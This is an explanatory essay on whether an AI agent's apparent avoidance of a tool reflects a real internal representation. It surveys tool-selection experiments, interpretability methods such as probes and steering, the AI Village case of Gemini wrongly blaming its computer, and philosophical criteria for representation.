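# Whether an AI Agent's Reluctance to Use a Tool Reflects a Real Internal Representation

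## What people mean when they say an agent avoids a tool

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, read their results and continue. A tool might be a web search, a database query, a command line or a function that sends an email. Agents use some tools more than others. For example, a coding agent may repeatedly search files with one command and never use the purpose-built search tool it also has. People who watch this tend to say that the agent likes one tool and doesn't like the other.

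The companies that build the models talk this way too. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, designed a way for the model to ask users questions. The team first added a field for questions to an existing tool that presents plans, but this mixed up two jobs. It next asked the model to write its questions in a special text format, but the model would add stray sentences, drop options or abandon the format. It then built a separate tool, AskUserQuestion, which shows the questions in a window and halts the agent until the user answers. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who wrote the account, reports that "Claude seemed to like calling this tool" and that its outputs worked well. When an agent skips or misuses a tool, users say that it dislikes the tool. On developer forums, for example, users describe a model that throws a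 fit whenever it has to use its file-editing tool.

Such remarks are harmless as shorthand. Shihipar is giving design advice, and "like" may mean only that the model called the tool readily and filled in its inputs correctly. But a reader can also take the sentence as a claim about something inside the model, and researchers now have some means of testing that claim.

### Avoidance, reluctance and projection

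An agent avoids a tool when it is observed using the tool less often than a stated baseline predicts. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* uses the previous model as the baseline. It tells users that Opus 4.7, left to decide, "reaches for those tools less often than 4.6 did", where the tools are web search, the user's files and connectors to services such as Google Drive. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* compares the same model at different settings of "effort", which controls how much the model thinks. At low effort, the model calls search and retrieval tools less often. Neither guide implies that its model is averse to searching.

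Whether an agent counts as avoiding its tools can depend on the baseline. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, compared three Chinese models. GLM-5.1 made the most tool calls over the full set of 1,969 questions, averaging 12.6, but on a harder track it made none in 65% of cases. The share of cases without a call rose from 31.3% to 62% for DeepSeek-V4 and stayed at 22% for Qwen3.6. GLM-5.1 therefore does not avoid its tools compared with the other two models on the full set, but it plainly does compared with Qwen3.6 on the harder questions.

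Reluctance is an inner state that someone attributes to an agent to explain why it avoids a tool. Avoidance alone doesn't show that this state exists, since an agent may skip the calculator for 12 + 7 without having any attitude to calculators. A model could also, in principle, have an unfavourable representation of a tool and still call it every time because the prompt requires it, in which case counting calls would not detect the representation.

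A looser usage falls between describing an agent's behaviour and making a claim about its inner state. It treats the agent as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts what it will do, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people see human traits in AI, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that current systems can support such "as-if" descriptions, but treat stronger attributions as a separate question, to be answered one capacity at a time. "It doesn't like the search tool" is a good prediction if the agent keeps skipping that tool. It would be just as good if the cause were a badly written tool description, so an observer can't infer the cause from the prediction's success.

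Projection means attributing a human-like state because of resemblance alone, without evidence about the agent's workings. Even a slight resemblance can be enough. Freire and colleagues describe the Heider-Simmel animation, whose viewers saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of a few triangles and circles, and ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding because of superficial cues. Language models provide much stronger cues, and the review calls the result "linguistic pareidolia", in which readers perceive a mind in sentences much as they perceive faces in clouds. An agent that writes, after a third failed edit, that it has had enough of the tool is writing what a frustrated programmer would write, and the text it learned from includes writing by many frustrated programmers.

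A claim based on projection is poorly supported, but it may still be true. Freire and colleagues say that not every psychological attribution to an artificial system is mistaken. Someone who infers dislike from a sulky message has projected, even if an experiment later finds a state that deserves the name, because they had no reason to prefer dislike to a simpler explanation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research into whether AI systems scheme, cites the principle of parsimony, which is not to explain behaviour by a complex cognitive process if a simpler explanation is available. Applying this principle to tool use requires knowing what the simpler explanations are, and therefore something about how a tool call happens.

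### How a tool call comes about

Before the user types anything, the developer's software assembles the scaffold, the fixed part of the prompt. It contains role instructions, a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts, and a template for formatting calls. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model never receives the code behind a developer's own tool, only the description and whatever results come back. An agent's reluctance to use such a tool must therefore come from the text it receives (the description, the request, earlier results) or from training.

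The software then adds the user's request and splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens and adjusts the numbers. At the last position of the prompt, the final layer produces a score for every token that could come next, and the software uses these scores to pick one.

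The first token a model generates often determines whether it calls a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in a mode where it does not write out its reasoning first. The model's first token is a special marker that opens the call if it uses a tool, and ordinary text if it answers directly. Changing a single word in the request can change the outcome. A request to *write* a function often triggers a call, while a request to *discuss* the same function, with the same tool and scaffold, can produce a prose answer. A model that writes out its reasoning first makes the same choice after the reasoning.

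After the marker, the model writes a tool's name and arguments as structured text. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software reads the call, carries out the search or command, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit or a refusal.

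An agent can pass over a tool by answering without opening a tool call, or by opening one and writing another tool's name. People who complain that an agent avoids the search tool rarely say which they saw.

### Looking inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. If the prompt contains the word "bank", each layer computes a new set of numbers at that word's position, and these differ between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Every method below uses activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these methods with formulas and examples.

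The residual stream is the running vector (an ordered list of numbers) at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. If $x^l$ is the vector on entering layer $l$, then

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + a^l + f^l,$$

where $a^l$ is what the layer's attention block adds after consulting other positions, and $f^l$ is what its feed-forward block adds after working on this position alone. In "river bank", an attention block can carry information from "river" to the position of "bank", and later layers then read the updated vector.

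A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher records activations from a thousand prompts, half of which contain an error message from an earlier search. If a probe trained on most of them can correctly identify which of the rest contain the message, the activations carry information about the error.

Unlike probes, which only read a model's activations, the remaining methods change the computation to test how the output changes. Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activations $x$ during a run, usually in the form $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that show some trait and subtract the average over prompts that show its opposite. Zhang and colleagues describe a happiness vector that changes the style of a model's writing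 even when the prompt is gloomy. Gong and colleagues found a vector of this kind for the decision to call a tool.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which of them account for a difference in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The experimenters scramble the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely, and then restore the original activations piece by piece. The activations that bring "Seattle" back carry the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

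Ablation means removing a component or direction from a model's computation to see what depended on it. In another experiment from the same survey, researchers found neurons that respond mainly to Chinese text and set them to zero. The model then switched from writing Chinese to writing English.

These methods all work on tool use as well as on landmarks and languages. Agreeing on which result would justify the word "reluctance" is harder than running them.

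### Rival explanations, and what each would have you fix

When the avoidance is real, or seems to be, at least seven explanations are in play.

- Prompt wording: the description of the tool or the phrasing of the request steers the model elsewhere, and *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to descriptions alone raised a tool's use up to tenfold in GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B.
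- A remembered failure: an old error message is still in the conversation, the model reads it again at every step, and it carries on as though the tool were broken.
- Habits from training: Claude has trained on thousands of successful runs with certain tool formats, and Anthropic says that it calls those tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same thing.
- A safety refusal: the model withholds the call because of what the call would do, whatever tool would do it.
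- A judgement that the tool is unnecessary: the model's activations encode that it can manage alone, a state that *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) separates from the later step of actually writing the call.
- A low valuation of the tool: the model has an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to it in its current context, and for this tool the value is low.
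- Chance or selective noticing: some skipped calls are luck, and observers remember the striking ones, much as the ape-language researchers in Summerfield and colleagues' account prized the chimpanzee Washoe's signing "water bird" at a swan without asking how often such pairs would turn up by chance.

Only a low valuation of the tool matches the literal meaning of "it doesn't like the tool." In everyday speech, believing that the tool is broken comes close, but a person can still like a bicycle they know is broken.

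Some of these explanations can be true together. A prompt's wording is outside the model, but it has to act through something inside. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, verbs like *discuss* act through internal features that signal that a tool is unnecessary, so "the prompt did it" and "the model judged the tool unnecessary" are both true of the same case. A remembered failure could similarly lower the model's valuation of a tool. An investigator who finds an outside cause therefore still has to ask what it changed inside the model.

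Why an agent avoids a tool matters to developers because the possible causes call for different fixes. Wording is the easiest to fix. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that Claude sometimes only offers suggestions when a user asks whether it can "suggest some changes", but makes the edit when told "Change this function". Opus 4.7 tends to search less, so Anthropic advises users to name the source they want it to consult. If the cause is a remembered failure, the developer should repair the tool and remove the old error from the conversation, because an error message later in the context can counteract a better tool description. If the cause is habit, it may help to offer the tool in a format the model was trained on. Anthropic publishes such formats for shell commands, file editing and a few other common tasks.

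When an agent refuses to use a tool, a developer who only words the instruction more forcefully has not considered whether the action should happen at all. When the model judges a tool unnecessary, there may be nothing to fix, because if the judgement is right, the agent gives the same answer sooner. If the model has the right information but fails to act on it, software can intervene. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests a method in which a probe reads the model's activations and the software then begins the reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". If the calls were skipped by chance, the remedy is to count more runs without changing the agent.

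Developers who guess wrong can make things worse. When an agent skips a tool, they often add "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" to the prompt. Anthropic warns that prompts written to fix underuse may now cause overuse on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and it recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead. An agent that was right to skip the tool will then spend time and money on unnecessary calls.

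A low valuation would be the hardest case to fix. A new description might raise the number of calls without changing the valuation, and a lasting repair would probably require further training or a different tool. The Claude Code team has replaced a tool for a somewhat similar reason. Its agent once kept a to-do list with a tool called TodoWrite, and the software inserted a reminder every five turns. As the models improved, Anthropic writes, "they found To-do lists limiting", because the reminders led Claude to stick to the list when it should have revised it. The team replaced TodoWrite with a tool that lets the model alter and delete tasks. "Found limiting" could describe a valuation, or merely a tool that no longer suited the work. The team didn't need to know which to replace the tool, but anyone who wanted to change the model instead would.

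## Checking whether the avoidance is real and whether the prompt explains it

Complaints that an agent avoids its search tool are usually based on a few remembered runs. Before looking inside the model, researchers need to count the agent's search calls and compare that count with the number expected from an agent with no preference among its tools.

Whether skipping a tool is a mistake depends on the task. An agent should use the currency tool to convert 100 dollars to euros, but it can skip the tool if the user only asks for the euro's currency code. The cleanest test gives the agent two tools that do the job equally well. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, built such sets of tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. An agent with no preference would choose each tool 50% of the time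 when there are two equivalent tools, and 33% of the time when there are three.

These baselines are valid only if the tools' positions in the list vary. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models that Li and colleagues tested chose the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. A developer who never changed the tools' positions would conclude that the agent avoids the second tool.

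The number of runs matters too. Suppose an agent picks the search tool in 3 runs out of 10, where an indifferent agent would pick it in half. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 3 out of 10, this gives a range of 11% to 60%, which includes 50%, so the agent may well be indifferent. For 30 out of 100, the range is 22% to 40%, which excludes 50%, so indifference is no longer plausible.

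The formula assumes independent runs, but calls within one session are not independent, because the agent reads its own earlier calls. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, found that three of four models settled into fixed routines, using the same groups of tools throughout at least half of the stretches measured. A hundred calls from one such session may carry little more information than one call. Ye therefore treated all sessions that shared a beginning as a single unit when computing intervals for the main accuracy score.

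### Skipped calls and needless calls

Researchers have written more about agents that call tools too often than about agents that call them too rarely. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2025) defines a model's overuse rate as $\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the share of all questions the model can answer without help and $\beta$ is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had an overuse rate above 50% on a set of grade-school maths problems.

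Training may cause some of this. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tracked models during reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer, and found that tool-calling turns rose by 65%. When they also rewarded efficiency, a 7-billion-parameter model took 66.7% fewer tool-calling turns and remained as accurate.

Underuse is also common. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a tool and 250 that did not. The models skipped the call on about 12% to 29% of the tasks that required one. On the tasks that did not, 17 models called a tool at most 1.61% of the time, while the two Llama-3.1 models did so 78% and 98% of the time. Soni's prompt told every model when to call a tool and when to answer directly, which probably explains part of the contrast with the overuse studies.

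A model can also overuse tools on one kind of task and underuse them on another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Qwen3-8B made needless calculator calls in 38.2% of arithmetic cases but failed to make a needed search in 17.9% of factual cases. Llama-3.2-3B failed to make a needed calculator call in 39.0% of arithmetic cases. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports both needless and missed calls from GPT-5.5. Anyone who says that a model "avoids tools" should therefore specify the tasks. They should also check whether the prompt discourages tool use, because *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* found that such prompts suppress needed calls as well as needless ones.

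A model can be right not to call a tool and still answer worse because the tool is available. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, with and without a related tool that could not help. The models answered 98.2% correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, yet its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. It could name the anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool in the prompt it replied that it could only provide weather information. In a log of calls, the model would appear to have correctly left the weather tool alone. A matched run without the tool is needed to show that the tool's presence changed the model's answer.

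### Changing one feature of the prompt at a time

Once the avoidance is established, the easiest way to look for its cause is to change one feature of the prompt and sample repeatedly to see whether the behaviour changes. Five of these counterfactual edits cover most of the outside causes.

| Change | What stays the same | What it means if the agent uses the tool again |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names of two tools | What each tool does | The name mattered |
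| Rewrite the description or the input fields | What the tool does | The wording or input format mattered |
| Reorder the list of tools | Every word about each tool | Position mattered |
| Clear the memory file | The request, the tools and the current conversation | A recorded event mattered |
| Start a fresh instance | The model, the tools and the request | Something in the conversation or memory mattered |

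Li and colleagues made the most careful comparison of names, descriptions and input formats. They took real variation as their starting point. Among the MCP tools they examined were 169 called "send_email", which used 78 different sets of input fields. For five common tasks they then built tools that differed in one respect only, and offered them to models from five companies. They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, in which the probability of choosing tool $i$ is

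$$\Pr(Y=i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the tool has the variant under test and 0 if not, $\beta$ measures the effect of that variant, and $\gamma_i$ measures the effect of the tool's place in the list. Fitting $\beta$ and $\gamma_i$ together keeps a preference for the tool listed first from being mistaken for a preference for its wording.

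Input fields had the largest effect. Among the estimates clearly different from zero, the median $\beta$ for input fields was 3.82, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 46. The median for server names was 1.48, which multiplies the odds by about 4. Tool names rarely mattered, and descriptions that explained the inputs tended to make selection more likely.

Renaming a single field can produce what looks like strong dislike of a tool. When Li and colleagues renamed the "to" field in an email tool to "recipient_id", the models chose that tool over its twin in only 1% to 10% of trials, compared with 35% to 51% when the field was renamed "receiver". Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" reads like a field for an identifier, which the user hadn't given, rather than an email address. The gap disappeared when both tools carried the same explanation of the field. The models' ordinary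 preferences also didn't stop them from choosing a tool the task required. When the user asked to copy someone in and only one tool had a field for that, every model chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

An agent may also neglect one tool because another has a more appealing description. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted misleading tools among the real ones, each designed to catch one kind of error. Some had inflated descriptions. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 skipped the plain converter and called "advanced_convert_units", whose description claimed research-grade accuracy. GPT-4.1 chose a tool of this type in 57.9% of the tasks that contained one. Someone tracking only the plain converter would have recorded avoidance. Removing the competing tool would test whether its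 presence explains the neglect.

When Anand and Chattaraj toned down the boasting, GPT-4.1's rate fell only to 49.2%, so the boasting did not fully explain why it called the tool. Averaged over tasks, the share of calls that went to planted tools ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Another kind of planted tool required a password-like key that the agent did not have. The six larger commercial models almost never called it, and avoidance in that case is simply good judgement.

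A tool's position in the list and the earlier conversation can affect whether a model uses it, even when neither is relevant to the task. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door, a list showing which key worked, and an optional tool that only repeated what the list showed. In fresh sessions, the model used this tool first in 14 of 48 cases. When the conversation opened with a user remarking that penguins are birds and the assistant replying "Understood", it did so in none of 48. The difference met a threshold Yin had set in advance in both batches of 24. In a follow-up with two usable keys, the model checked first in 9 of 12 sessions when the checking tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was.

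Yin then asked the model to explain its first step in four finished sessions. It gave eight explanations, citing caution or the list of keys, and none mentioned the order of the tools.

The penguin result also complicates the last row of the table. A fresh instance lacks both the suspicious memory and any earlier conversation, and the missing conversation alone can change how a model uses its tools. A fair comparison therefore also needs runs with a harmless history of similar length.

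### Tools that have failed before

Ye's experiment is directly relevant to remembered failures. Four models did scheduling tasks with three groups of tools that took the same inputs and did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and a call to the others returned a bare failure message. After a set number of turns, the working group changed without notice. Ye saved the session at that point and continued it several times, changing the working group in some continuations and keeping it the same in a control. Any difference between the continuations must come from the change or from chance.

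When a group of tools that had never worked before became the reliable one, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite left it out on 57% of turns, compared with 19% in the control. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left it out on 34%, compared with 6%. The tools' descriptions don't explain this, because Ye kept the wording neutral and varied the order between sessions. GPT-5.5 left the newly reliable group out on only 13% of turns, mostly because it kept calling several groups at once.

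Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently and to switch after a failure. Over all the stretches in which a new group of tools became reliable, the share of turns that omitted that group fell from 18% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For those two models, the avoidance was a way of handling feedback that one instruction could override. The instruction barely helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (61% to 52%), and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5 got worse (34% to 44%). The avoidance that persisted in these last two models might reflect a belief that the new tools are broken, or it might only repeat what the transcript already contains, and Ye's counts are consistent with both explanations.

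Agents don't always avoid unreliable tools, either. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models on tools with deliberately corrupted results. The models adopted false web-search results 68.0% of the time, and they often made more calls than they did with a working tool. Ye's broken tools failed visibly, while the corrupted ones returned plausible answers, and an agent can hardly avoid a tool because of failures it never noticed.

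### Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village

The best-known case of an agent losing trust in its tools comes from the AI Village, a project that gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access, persistent memories and a shared chat. In the summer of 2025, the agents competed to run online shops. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept misclicking. Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini recorded these errors in its memory as system faults, and so came to expect that the next misclick would be a fault too. It published a plea for help from "a trapped AI". In its account of the contest, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, it described "catastrophic system failures".

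The record shows that Gemini had practical difficulty clicking, explained that difficulty falsely, and formed an expectation based on the explanation. It doesn't establish that Gemini avoided the interface, let alone came to hate its computer, because the agent kept clicking for much of the time and nobody compared its use of the interface with a baseline. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh instance would develop the same pattern or whether this one's history produced it. We can't tell from the Village, because it runs one instance of each model with one memory.

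An experiment could test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro blames the system because of the explanation recorded in its memory. Many copies would start the same task, some with an empty memory, some with the original one, and some with a memory of equal length that recorded the same failures as the agent's own misclicks. If only the copies with the original memory blamed the system from the start, the recorded explanation would be responsible. The copies with an empty memory would need to run for days, though. They would probably misclick as well, and some might then write the same false explanation into their notes. Giving the original memory to a different model would test whether the text alone is enough to make any model blame the system.

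If clearing the memory stopped the avoidance, that would show that the belief came from a text file, but not that the model had no internal state corresponding to it. The model rereads the file at each step, and its activations may then encode that the interface is broken. Similarly, a person who reads "out of order" on a lift door believes that the lift is broken, even though the belief came from a sign and will end when the sign is removed. The fresh-instance test can therefore distinguish a lasting disposition from one that the context supplies, but finding out whether the context produces a belief, a low valuation or just a continuation of the same pattern requires examining the activations.

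A later episode is suggestive but just as hard to interpret. In June 2026 the same agent again became convinced that something was wrong with its computer, this time that an adversary was sabotaging it. The AI Village team asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that Gemini ran basic network tests that disproved the theory, formally retracted it and went back to work, all in one afternoon. The conversation didn't retrain the model, so the conviction must have depended heavily on what was in its context. Its return after a year could be due to a disposition in the model or to old notes. It is also unclear which kind of help resolved the problem, because the helpers could argue with Gemini and, as AI Village's *Saving Gemini* explains, could take over its computer on request.

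### A habit from training

If the avoidance persists through every edit to the prompt, training is a likely cause. In *Better Models* (July 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher described a possible example involving Pi, an open-source coding agent. Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as "requireUnique" or "in_file", and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not do this. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, every character of the edit itself was correct.

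Ronacher hypothesises that the newer models were trained in Claude Code or something very like it. Claude Code silently discards any fields it doesn't recognise in a call to its edit tool, which takes a flat set of fields, including an optional one. A model that invented a field during training would still have completed the task and earned its reward. Such a model might learn to strongly favour the flat format without learning to avoid invented fields, and then make mistakes with Pi's nested list.

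This hypothesis is more about clumsiness than avoidance, since the models did call the tool. But a user who watches an agent fail repeatedly may well say that it hates the tool, and the error messages that build up in the conversation could make later calls less likely.

In the limited evidence available, fresh one-line requests to edit a file never reproduced the fault. Ronacher needed another user's transcripts to reproduce it, and when he continued one of those sessions, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate. An investigator who had tested only a fresh instance would have attributed the fault to the conversation rather than the model, but the older models' success suggests that training matters too. To separate the two effects, an investigator has to run old and new models on both fresh prompts and long transcripts.

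Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training, but they can test the hypothesis. If it is right, giving Pi's tool Claude Code's exact fields should remove most of the failures on the same transcripts. But the failures might also disappear because flat formats are easier to use. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models from several companies preferred separate fields to grouped ones. Testing a flat format with unfamiliar field names would help distinguish the two explanations. If the newer models handled it as badly as Pi's nested list, familiarity would be the better explanation.

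## What would count as an internal representation of reluctance

To establish that a language model internally represents reluctance to use a tool, a test would have to show that the model has a state with a content we can specify (for example, that this tool is a poor option), that the same state recurs in other contexts, and that the model uses it when choosing. Finding an internal cause is not enough, because every skipped call has one. Whenever an agent skips its search tool, some pattern of activations made a search call less likely than whatever the model wrote instead, even if the model simply took the first tool on the list.

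The word "representation" is used in two senses. Machine-learning researchers often apply it to any intermediate activation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the stricter sense from cognitive science, in which a representation has to explain why the system succeeded at a task it would have failed without representing the property. A claim about reluctance needs the stricter sense because it is meant to explain why the agent didn't use the tool.

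### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. The criteria are easiest to apply to an agent that supposedly skips its search tool because it represents the tool as broken.

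Carrying information is a low bar. Smoke carries information about fire, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, and thermometers carry information about temperature. Harding measures the information with a standard formula,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property $Z$ (here, whether the tool is broken) and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations $h$. A probe's error on new examples puts a ceiling on the remaining uncertainty, so an accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about $Z$. An agent that has just received an error message from the search tool would almost certainly pass, whether or not the message had any effect on its choice.

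To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher changes the activations so that probes for "broken" become less certain, while probes for other properties, such as the topic of the request, give nearly the same answers as before. Ideally this holds for every plausible probe, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the information, but in practice researchers train several. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding's paper gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model was using information about singular and plural, removing it should bring the two verbs to about 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be the expected effect, because the model would still prefer the singular verb.

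The matching test for the search tool starts with a broken tool that the agent sensibly skips. Removing the internal information that the tool is broken should make the agent waste calls on it. If the agent stops calling tools altogether, or starts writing malformed calls, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

Suppose a developer repairs the tool and the agent still skips it. If the state means "broken", it is now wrong, and pushing it towards "working" should bring back the searches and improve the answers. This possibility of error helps to distinguish a state about the tool from one that only reflects the error message. A researcher could also test the difference by pasting the same message into a story about somebody else's computer, or by telling the agent, without any error message, that the provider closed the service last week. A state that means "this tool is broken"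 should respond to the news about the provider but not to the story.

Dislike of a tool fits this last criterion, that a representation can be wrong, less well than a belief that the tool is broken, because no fact outside the model makes a low valuation of a working tool false. Philosophers disagree about whether the criterion is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for beliefs. An investigator could reasonably drop it for valuations too, but would then need another way to show that the state's content is "unfavourable", such as changing what the model prefers and checking that the state changes with it.

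*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting explanations less general. This matters for tools because someone who says an agent dislikes its search tool presumably means more than that it skips the tool on one set of trivia questions.

### From avoidance to reluctance, one premise at a time

Written out in full, the inference from behaviour to an inner state looks like this:

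1. The agent uses the search tool less often than an indifferent agent would.
2. Something inside the model causes the difference.
3. The cause is a state about the search tool, and the model enters it in other contexts too.
4. That state represents the tool as unfavourable.
5. Therefore, the agent is reluctant to use the search tool.

Testing Premise 1 means counting runs and comparing the count with a baseline. The premise is false more often than people expect, as the list-order effects in Li and colleagues' experiments show.

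Premise 2 is the trivial reading again, and it is true whenever premise 1 is. That certainty makes the argument tempting. The avoidance shows only that something in the model produced it, but people feel that they have found the reluctance.

Premise 3 is the first substantive step. An agent that favours whichever tool is listed first has an internal cause for neglecting search, but that cause concerns the tool's position in the list, so moving search to the top would end the neglect. A state about the search tool should still appear when the tool is renamed or the request is on a new topic, and should disappear when a different tool replaces the search tool.

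Recurrence and causal strength need separate tests, because the state with the strongest effect on behaviour may not be the one that recurs most reliably. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares two ways of building steering vectors for a concept and tests the vectors in formats other than the one used to build them, such as French instead of English, or multiple choice instead of open answers. The vectors with smaller effects were more stable across formats.

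The rival explanations for premise 4 are other states that could make the agent skip the same calls. Each predicts a different response to a change in the situation. If the agent believes the tool is broken, it should resume calling it after credible news of a repair. If it judges the tool unnecessary, it should resume when given a harder question. If it believes the action is forbidden, it should resume when given permission. If it places a low value on the tool, it should keep choosing an equivalent tool despite all these changes. Call counts alone rarely include these comparisons, so premise 4 usually has the least evidence.

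The conclusion follows if "reluctant" means only that the agent has an unfavourable representation of the tool that explains the avoidance. If it means that the agent feels reluctant, the argument needs another premise, which none of the four supplies.

### Whether predictive success is enough

Some philosophers would consider this argument's standard too strict. Daniel Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance, then it really does have them in the only sense that matters, and we don't need to inspect its internals further.

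Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" explains why he didn't regard this as make-believe. He argued that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it piece by piece. His main example was Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. Someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid with far less computation than someone who computes every cell, but will occasionally be wrong when a glider hits something. Likewise, "It avoids the search tool unless you name a source" may condense a thousand logs into one sentence, which would make the pattern in those logs real in Dennett's sense.

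The usual reply is that different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in an enormous table written in advance. It would be as predictable as an intelligent speaker, yet Block thought it plainly had no intelligence of its own. Two agents could likewise skip the search tool equally often, one because of a habit from training and the other because of an old error message.

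Dennett can answer part of this by pointing out that the two agents would behave differently once the developer cleared the conversation, so a description that covered more situations would distinguish them without anyone examining their internals. He would be right, but he would also be conceding most of what a mechanist needs. "Dislikes the tool" and "thinks the tool is unnecessary" may summarize the existing logs equally well. Dennett accepted that two observers could see different patterns in the same data, with no deeper fact to decide between them. For a language model, there often is such a fact, because a researcher can change one internal state and see which description still predicts the model's behavior.

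Morgan's canon, a rule of parsimony from the study of animals, is another reason for caution. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. His fox terrier learned to open a garden gate by putting its head through the railings in many places until, by chance, it did so under the latch and lifted it. A visitor who had not watched the dog learn, as Morgan had, might well have concluded that it understood latches. By the same rule, we should not attribute an agent's avoidance of a tool to dislike if list order, wording or old error messages would account for it.

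However, it isn't obvious which processes in a language model count as "lower" in the sense of Morgan's canon. Representing frustration may take the network no more computation than keeping a running count of errors. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't rule out a higher process when we have independent evidence that the animal is capable of it, and some such evidence exists for language models.

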